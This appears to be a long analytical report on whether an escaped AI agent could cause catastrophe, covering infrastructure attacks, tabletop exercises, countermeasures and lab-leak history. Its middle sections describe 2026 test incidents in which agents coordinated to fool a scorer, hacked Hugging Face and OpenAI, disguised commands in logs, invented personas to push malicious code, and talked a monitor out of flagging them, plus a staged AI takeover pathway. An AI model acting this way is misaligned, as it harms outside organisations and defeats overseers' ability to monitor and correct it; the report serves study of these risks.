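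The letter is about human "bad actors" and doesn't mention rogue agents. Screening would still help against such agents, because one posing as a researcher would face the same check as a person doing so. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would make screening compulsory. A newer federal policy covers only federally funded science, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. Congress would have to act to cover everyone else.

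### What the worst cyberattack cost

An attack on electricity, fuel or water would seem to suit an agent better, because it could do most of the work through a computer. Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous agents built by armed forces for cyberattacks could cause a catastrophe this way without being superintelligent. A software agent can copy itself and keep going, whereas a rogue drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. States also have reasons to aim such agents at civilian infrastructure, since the threat may deter their enemies. A small state might even want an agent that retaliates automatically if its government is destroyed. If a military agent escaped, its harmful aims would need no separate explanation, because it would have been built to cause harm.

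In mid-2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent like this. They wrote that existing tools could already help with every stage of an attack, but were still weakest at choosing and carrying out the final objective without human direction. Their definition of catastrophe is also rather broad. It comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. The tsunami killed about 230,000 people, roughly a fortieth of ten million.

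NotPetya is probably the most expensive cyberattack on record. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released this worm through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread by itself to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not recover them. The drug company Merck put its losses at about $870 million and the delivery company FedEx at about $400 million. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

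NotPetya is a better guide than Slammer to what a hostile worm can do, because its makers meant to cause damage. But it caused no known deaths, and its $10 billion in damage was only about 0.01% of the world's economic output that year. Ten such attacks would reach the survey's $100 billion threshold, and a hundred would reach the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's argument.

For a cyberattack to kill millions of people, it would probably have to stop the supply of power, water or food across large regions for weeks. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within six hours by going to the substations and switching the power back on by hand. This worked because the hackers hadn't destroyed the heavy equipment and the manual controls still existed. An agent with many copies could attack hundreds of utilities at once and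 attack again after each repair, and there might not be enough engineers to keep up. This is a real possibility, but nothing on record resembles it, even though several governments have spent decades developing cyberweapons.

### Money and influence

An agent could also gather money and influence without violence, at least at first. This differs from the "gradual disempowerment" that Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, though people sometimes confuse the two. In their scenario, AI systems outperform people in more and more jobs until companies and governments have little need for human workers or voters. That process involves many AIs that people deploy on purpose, so it could happen without an escape.

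A single escaped agent would use money mostly to pay for things like computing power and human help. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. At the processor rental prices given earlier, that would keep 100,000 copies of a small model running for 11 to 21 months. It would also pay for a lot of human help. But the thieves belonged to a state programme with years of practice at laundering money, and even that theft did no lasting damage to the world's financial system.

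The slow route gives investigators the most time. But many of the steps would look like ordinary business, and if the agent bought services through front companies, investigators might have little reason to look.

### An exercise in which everyone pulled the plug

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race to build superhuman AI. An exercise in Washington, D.C., based on the scenario brought together well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials. During the game, an AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss, and the players responded by shutting down AI across the world and unplugging the servers. According to one participant, this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was already hiding on a few computers. In the discussion at the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because the AI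 would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find some way to expand.

RAND ran a similar exercise, reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. The participants played senior US security officials advising the president about a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computers with no known motive. The participants needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could decide how to deal with other countries. People can start treating patients before they know where a pathogen came from, but a government that guesses wrong about the source of a cyberattack could retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with it.

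Exercises like these are good for finding steps that people forgot to plan. In the Washington game, the players switched off the AIs that might have helped them search for the rogue one and acted as if they had plenty of time. It is easy to imagine people making both mistakes in a real crisis.

An exercise can't show how likely an outcome is. Somebody had to decide how capable the AI was and whether it could run on the remaining machines, and those decisions largely determined the result. If the players had really unplugged every data centre, a very capable AI on a few ordinary computers might have been extremely slow, or unable to run at all. The players also only predicted that the AI would win, and a different group might have predicted something else.

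### Whether other AIs could match a rogue one

In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people could also use any plan a rogue AI uses to gain power, if they had equally capable AIs on their side. Unplugging every AI makes sense only if those AIs are of no use.

The strategy-stealing argument takes its name from game theory. Suppose rogue AIs control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and 99 groups of people with loyal AIs control 1 per cent each. If every group copies the rogue AIs' strategy, each of the 100 players can expect to end up with 1 per cent of the total influence, so people keep about 99 per cent on average. On this argument, a lone escaped agent is in a very poor position, because it starts with almost nothing and AI companies own millions of chips.

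Christiano called it an assumption because it can fail, and he listed many ways it might. If nobody knows how to make a capable AI reliably loyal, the 99 per cent may be held by systems that nobody can trust with the job. If people insist on approving every step, or allow only simple instructions, their AIs may be too slow to keep up with one that doesn't wait for approval. People also wouldn't want to copy some strategies. A government, for example, could hardly break into hospitals' computers to get processing power, as a rogue agent can.

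The calculation also assumes a fixed total, so that one side can gain only what another loses. In a pandemic or a nuclear war, everyone can lose. People need air, food and medicine, while an AI needs only its machines, so it may be able to threaten things that matter far more to people than to itself. Christiano answered, roughly, that loyal AIs could shelter people until the conflict was over.

The assumption is about who has influence over the future in the long run, which limits what we can conclude from it about catastrophe. People could keep 99 per cent of that influence and still lose ten million lives in the first month. The assumption therefore works quite well against the fear that one escaped agent takes over the world, but much less well against the fear that one releases a disease.

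### Last resorts

If other AIs could not contain the agent, governments might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

| Measure | Would it work? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | Very uncertain | Massive damage to infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear war |
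| Shutting down the internet | A complete shutdown is probably impossible, and a partial one would slow the AI without removing it | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services |
| AI tools that spread by themselves and either use up the rogue AI's computing power or delete it | Relatively more likely, but speculative | Less physical damage, but people might lose control of the tools |

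Each pulse would be strong only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings would shield many computers, and nobody can find out how many without setting off a real explosion. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the first explosion for an attack. The power cuts would also hurt people, who would need electricity and communications to deal with whatever was left of the AI.

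The internet cannot be shut down from a single point, because it has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, along with satellites and private links. The United States has more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based there. But other computers keep copies of the system's records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day if those servers went offline. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, so it might not need the names.

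Vermeer seems most hopeful about "hunter/killer" AI, which would search for the rogue AI and remove it. Such a tool could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But this raises the strategy-stealing problem again in a more practical form, because to win, the tool might need the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous, and people might not be able to control anything that capable.

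He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so prevention and planning matter a great deal. But he is considering a very demanding case, in which the AI threatens humanity, can act in the physical world and might survive without human maintainers. He also leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre, although he considers them likely to be critical to any overall strategy. These measures would be the first response to an agent that needs rented processors and working power stations.

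### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put more of the effort into making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

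Kapoor and Narayanan had explained part of the reasoning in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. A salesperson and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so restrictions on the model can prevent only some of the fraud. Email filters and browsers can catch it wherever the message came from. Similarly, patching a server makes it harder for an escaped agent to break into, even if defenders don't know which model the agent uses or what its goal is.

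DNA screening is a defence of this kind, and Kapoor signed the June letter alongside people who are much more worried about superintelligence than he is. The signatories wrote that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another RAND exercise, in which proposals for preparing the government for advanced AI included better biological surveillance and early warning. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual backups for critical infrastructure, like the ones that helped restore power in Ukraine.

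*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a more ambitious case for the same approach. Defences that could stop even a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also protect people from a hostile state or company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Solving alignment wouldn't do that, because an obedient AI would do whatever its owner told it to. With such defences, even open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival.

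That is hard to achieve when defences have to work against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Resilience is also slow to build and depends on thousands of utilities, hospitals and companies that have other things to pay for. Many owners never installed the patch that would have stopped Slammer. But partial success could still prevent a global catastrophe. If early warning cut the deaths in a pandemic from 12 million to two million, it would keep the toll below the ten-million standard without stopping the agent that caused the pandemic.

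### From today's agents to a superintelligent one

Today's agents probably couldn't complete the later stages of any of these routes on their own. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown to be that dangerous. An agent can check whether it has got into a server, but it can't rehearse a war or a pandemic to see how governments react, and its first serious mistake might expose it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks it can verify and on open-ended ones.

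AI abilities have changed so fast that this assessment could be out of date within a year or two. It also assumes the agent acts alone. A person who wanted to cause a catastrophe could supply the aims, money and physical labour that an agent lacks, so for now an agent with a human accomplice is a bigger worry than an escaped agent acting alone.

The danger from an agent about as capable as a skilled person depends heavily on whether it can improve itself. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines a model that runs away from its developer because it considers designing a successor too risky. A more capable successor might not share its goals, so the model would have to solve the alignment problem in secret before it could trust one. Such an agent would stay near its current level, at least for a while. It would resemble a criminal organisation with many identical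 members who don't sleep, and the police would have AIs of their own. Christiano's argument is most convincing in this case, provided the agent doesn't have access to a weapon such as a pathogen.

A superintelligent agent would change nearly all of these answers. It might persuade people to do the physical work without making them suspicious, and find new routes through a damaged internet. One system might have all four abilities on RAND's list, which Vermeer thinks is plausible and could even happen by accident. Whether anyone could stop it would depend mostly on what other AIs existed at the time. Defenders would have nothing comparable if the first superintelligent system ever built escaped, but if the twentieth did, they might have 19 others, although some could share its flaws.

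A weaker agent that can't safely improve itself is strongest, relative to everyone else, on the day it escapes, because developers keep releasing better models that can help find it. A worldwide shutdown of AI would remove the defenders' advantage unless it also stopped the escaped copies.

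## What AI agents have done outside their limits

Beginning in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed seven incidents in which AI agents had attacked real targets on the internet. All seven happened during cybersecurity tests in which the testers had asked the agents to break into something and had switched off some of the safeguards that ordinary users get. The incidents are therefore good evidence of what agents can do when their limits fail, but weaker evidence of how often agents in everyday use would try to attack real targets.

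### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident arose from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let an attacker reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

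OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and offline, each in its own sandbox, but they all installed their tools from the same internal store of software packages. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began to leave their own. OpenAI says in its technical report that by 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

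The store crashed on 4 July under the agents' traffic. OpenAI discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July. The rebuild wiped the agents' messages, but the agents had a new message board within about a day. OpenAI notes that these agents had been in training while the earlier board existed, so wiping the messages probably didn't remove what the model had learned from them.

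Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist later investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It traces the main board to one agent, which had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

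Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. However, they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to fool the scorer. An agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, became the main organiser. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

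The attack on Hugging Face came out of this project. The agents targeted its private data because it might include records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help, and about 700 took part in all. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. OpenAI says they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

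At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools, locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the last recorded action at 14:14 that day.

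The agents gained nothing from this, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Accounts of the motive differ somewhat. Early reports, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said the models broke in to steal the answers. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a main motive. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, since many had already decided that their tasks had no solution. Wanting to learn about the scorer is more worrying, because an agent that can fool an automatic judge has some of the skills needed to fool a human one. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because the group might find them useful. Bengio had predicted subgoals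 of roughly this kind, though here they still served the aim of passing a test.

### The later break-in at OpenAI

The agents broke into OpenAI's own systems too. On 13 July, they took a key from the package store and could use it to create administrator credentials. Six days later, in a separate test, agents running a different unreleased model found the key and the tools for using it where the earlier agents had left them. They used these to regain administrator access. Agents also took full control of a research cluster that day and gained access to credentials for some of OpenAI's cloud services. OpenAI says this activity set off the alert that started its response.

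On 20 July, OpenAI connected the alert to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. It stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. They then found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI never lost the ability to switch the agents off, but it took nine days to find the last relevant model on its own computers.

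In the break-in of 19 July, the keys and tools outlasted the agents that had made them, and a new agent could continue where the others had stopped. No agent had to keep running or copy itself, and the later agents didn't share the earlier ones' weights. Shutting down every running instance would not have prevented this unless OpenAI had also found the keys and tools.

OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It is less clear whether anyone committed a crime. The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking offences depend on knowingly breaking in, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

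### What the outside investigators could check

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed on seven questions. This scope left out the first message boards in May, the break-in of 19 July and OpenAI's own response. The investigators also didn't study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and they couldn't run the research model to find out.

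OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators needed AI models to read the transcripts because there were about 1,300, most far too long for a person to read in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although it was one of the two models in the attack. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and may have exaggerated how impressive they were. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

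In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent disguised at least one action, so that the record showed a different command from the one it ran. The examples the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI and Hugging Face also reconstructed the main events, so the account of them doesn't rely on this investigation alone. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. The conclusions about what most of the agents were trying to achieve are less certain, because they rely heavily on summaries by an unreliable reader.

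### AISI's tests

AISI's incident was much smaller. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models, and deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in ten of those runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

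Most of the actions came from one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

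AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The team ended every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the test live or had told the agents to leave real people alone.

The agents had not escaped from their sandbox or tried to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the permitted limits. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped those limits in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure when the main agent understood that its targets were real.

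Much as in the OpenAI incident, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found and used these. The ten runs were therefore not independent, and one in five is probably a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would overstep if each run started with nothing left from earlier ones.

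### Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

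In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, after considerable effort to create the account it needed. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026.

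In another incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. They copied several hundred rows of its data, and Anthropic later said records had also been deleted. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and a later search found a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, and the attack had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

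At first, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had believed that its targets were simulated. After more analysis, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. The researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points, with clearer signs that the internet was real. Claude became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

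The research model's good behaviour may also have been luck, because when Anthropic reran that incident, the model usually continued its attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Monitoring an agent's reasoning can also fail. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because Claude's argument that nothing was real convinced the monitor too.

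Much less is public about the incident at Meta. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration gave one of Meta's models access to the internet, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. In a letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned the company's containment and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards. Meta promised a report once it had finished investigating.

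Irregular, an outside testing company, built the test environments in five of the seven incidents, including Meta's and all four of Anthropic's. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* quotes the company as saying it "unintentionally" gave models access to the internet.

This is one reason not to use Anthropic's figures as an escape rate. Its first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six were runs of the same test against the same company, and all of them had an open connection to the internet. The rate would have been close to zero if somebody had closed the connection, and it might have been far higher if every test had contained a similar trap. As in the earlier calculation with a shared flaw, failure is common under a few conditions, and the average doesn't show this.

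### Was any of these a full escape?

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agents leave their sandbox? | Yes, through previously unknown flaws | No, since AISI allowed internet access | Yes, through a connection open by mistake | Yes, through a connection open by mistake |
| Could the developer or tester still shut them down? | Yes, but finding every version took nine days | Yes, within an hour of the alert | Yes, but nobody was watching | Not disclosed |
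| Did a copy of the model run elsewhere? | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Did anything persist? | Keys and tools, which later agents used | Accounts and instructions, which later agents used | A malicious package, for about an hour | Not disclosed |
| Who was harmed? | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Nobody, as far as AISI found | The organisations that Claude broke into | One other company |
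| What ended it? | A mass stop of unknown cause, then Hugging Face and OpenAI | AISI's security team | One model stopped itself, and nobody intervened in the other runs | Not disclosed |

None of the seven incidents is a confirmed full escape. Anthropic says Claude didn't copy itself out in any of the first three. The OpenAI agents came closer in one respect, because they installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that kept checking for new commands. But the model that chose those commands was still running on OpenAI's computers, and when its runs ended, nothing was left to direct the program.

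OpenAI's incident was the only one of the seven in which agents are known to have defeated a working barrier to reach the internet. In the others, agents used access that somebody had given them, deliberately or by mistake. Using such access shows less ability than defeating a barrier, although many headlines called all of these incidents escapes. But the agent's motives may be just as bad, and the damage to the victim can be the same.

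The harm was also far from catastrophic. Nobody died, and the known damage was mostly stolen data, exposed credentials and cleanup costs. The NotPetya cyberattack did far more damage in 2017. The incidents are mainly relevant to the first two of the five premises. They show that agents can take harmful actions that nobody asked for, and that at least one large group could break out. They provide little evidence that an agent could survive without its developer's hardware, and none that it could kill millions of people.

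### One agent or 1,200?

One agent posted the first message on OpenAI's main message board, but if OpenAI had switched it off that evening, another would probably have taken its place. Many instances of the same model were stuck on tasks they couldn't finish, and each had a similar reason to look for help. Other agents had set up a separate board by a different method about five hours earlier, and agents found several further ways to communicate, so the first agent to post on the main board doesn't seem equivalent to the first case in an epidemic.

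Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability would not have reached, even in a very long run. In a group, one agent could ruin its own run to test an idea, and the others would still have the result. But individual agents also mattered. The same agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and the attack lost momentum when the main coordinators stopped. The attack is consistent with Crawley and Tanaka's theory that larger groups succeed more often, but nobody has repeated it with a lone agent to measure the difference.

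This case fits one of the meanings of "a single AI" described earlier, that of one model with many instances. OpenAI had started all the agents, so none had to replicate, and only the behaviour spread. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off joined it, often after reasoning that it was unethical or outside their task. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO", which it took as permission. Similarly, Wu and colleagues had found in experiments that agents that rarely began harmful work often continued it.

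Some agents refused to take part. A few wrote that the attack was clearly wrong and left the board, and others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Their refusals made little difference because the attack didn't need every agent. If safety training made 95 per cent of 1,200 agents refuse, 60 would still be willing.

The Anthropic incidents are better evidence of what a lone agent can do. In each run, a single instance of Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours, and in some runs it got into real companies with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. One agent can therefore do real damage to a poorly defended target. But a fully escaped agent would start without the advantages that made the Hugging Face attack so large. The 1,200 agents in that attack had free computing power and a shared place to work, and nobody was looking for them for most of that week.

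### Halfway to a takeover, or a badly run test?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave the most alarming assessment. She wrote in a personal essay after the investigation that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers had known about six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

In the takeover she has in mind, agents first set up a hidden rogue deployment on an AI company's computers. As the company builds more capable models, the hidden agents recruit them and use them to weaken the systems that might detect the deployment. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls the development of new models. If governments and armed forces have come to depend on those models by then, the group could seize power.

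Cotra expects agents to be able to take the first of these steps by around the end of February 2027, about six months after her essay. She does not predict a takeover by that date. She was struck by how much had changed at once. Earlier cheating had involved single agents that altered a test or looked up an answer. In this case, more than a thousand agents worked as a group, pursued plans that lasted longer than any one agent's run, and tried to falsify the record. They put little effort into hiding from people because they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. She worries that a group that did try to hide from people might give no warning.

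Whether "halfway" is right depends on which steps one counts. The agents would still need aims that outlast a test and the ability to hide from people who are looking for them. They were not good at hiding in July. They crashed the package store, got in each other's way, and left their plans in reasoning that anybody at OpenAI could have read. Much of the incident fits METR's earlier judgement, in its *Frontier Risk Report*, that a rogue deployment would be small and not very robust. But the events of 19 July look like a small version of Cotra's second step, since a new model took over what earlier agents had built.

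Sceptics see the incident as a badly run test. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, with no acceptable way to give up, and connected them all to a store with serious flaws. Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Alan Woodward thought the models had merely cheated.

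OpenAI's figures support much of this. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but hadn't applied them to these tests. It says the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

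Some tests of hacking skills give the model internet access. AISI says human attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Irregular gives much the same reason, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during tests.

The sceptics are probably right about how the agents got out, and right that closing a few gaps would have prevented most of these incidents. They explain less well why the agents behaved as they did once they were out. Anthropic began with nearly the same explanation, that a misconfiguration had misled an otherwise well-behaved model, but dropped that explanation after testing it. Impossible tasks don't account for all of AISI's cases either.

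Even if safeguards make each agent 100 times less likely to attack, a company that runs 100 times as many agents should expect the same number of attacks as before. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Anyone who downloads an open-source model can run it without a sandbox or monitors, so the conditions that sceptics blame for the Hugging Face attack could become fairly common.

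## What pathogen releases have done

Laboratories have a much longer record of accidentally releasing pathogens than AI companies have of losing control of agents. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) found reports of 70 accidental leaks between 1901 and 2024. People in the wider community became infected in 56 of these, and at least one person died in 29. Nearly all the outbreaks stayed small, but one probably became a pandemic, and nobody knows whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak.

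### Five accidental releases

| Release | Known human cases | Deaths | Did it pass between people? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, China or the Soviet Union, 1977 | Millions | Disputed, often put at about 700,000 | Yes, worldwide | Nothing at the time, though a new strain displaced it in 2009 |
| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | 2 | 1 | Once | Isolation, quarantine and vaccination |
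| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 96 (official count) | 66 (official count) | No | It ran out of exposed people |
| SARS, Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, 2003–2004 | 13 | 1 | Only in Beijing | Isolation and quarantine |
| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, 2019 | 10,528 | None reported | Hardly ever | The authorities closed the source |

The influenza strain appeared in north-east China in May 1977, then in the Soviet Union, and soon afterwards around the world. It belonged to a subtype, H1N1, that had disappeared from people in 1957, and its genes almost matched those of strains from about 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so 27 years of circulation should have made its genes quite different. The obvious explanation is that the virus had been frozen for most of that time. It mainly infected people too young to have been exposed to the earlier H1N1 strains, and most of them had a mild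 illness.

How the frozen virus reached people is less clear. A laboratory worker may have caught it, or it may have spread from a trial of a vaccine containing live, weakened virus. Many samples from the outbreak grew poorly at higher temperatures, which is typical of weakened vaccine strains. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in April 1976 had already urged extreme caution over plans for live vaccines against another H1N1 strain, because the vaccine virus might spread.

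*The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* considers a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial the most likely origin, while *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* says that nobody has confirmed either theory. If the virus came from a vaccine trial, its developers gave it to people on purpose, so better laboratory containment wouldn't have prevented the pandemic. Either way, this is the best-supported case of human error starting a pandemic, but the usual estimate of deaths is less than a tenth of the ten million that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind.

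The smallpox case was far easier to control, because officials had a good vaccine that works even shortly after exposure and because smallpox spreads mostly once patients are visibly ill. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill in August 1978, ten months after the world's last natural case. She died in September, and her mother caught the disease but recovered. Health officials traced several hundred contacts, vaccinated them and kept many at home. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through the building's air ducts, but a court later cleared the university, and the route remains uncertain.

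At Sverdlovsk, workers at a Soviet military plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the machines then ran for several hours without a replacement. Most of the victims lived or worked within four kilometres, though animals fell ill up to 60 kilometres away. Dhawan and colleagues cite witnesses who put the death toll at about 105, but the true number may never be known because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only 13 years later. Such concealment would have been disastrous with a contagious disease, but anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak ended after about six weeks.

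SARS spreads from person to person. Six people caught it at laboratories where they worked or studied in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after the main epidemic had ended. Five infected nobody else, but the sixth, a graduate student in Beijing, travelled home by train while ill. Her mother caught SARS while looking after her and died. A nurse who had treated the student also caught it and infected five more people. Officials quarantined at least 747 people, and the outbreak stopped after three generations of infection.

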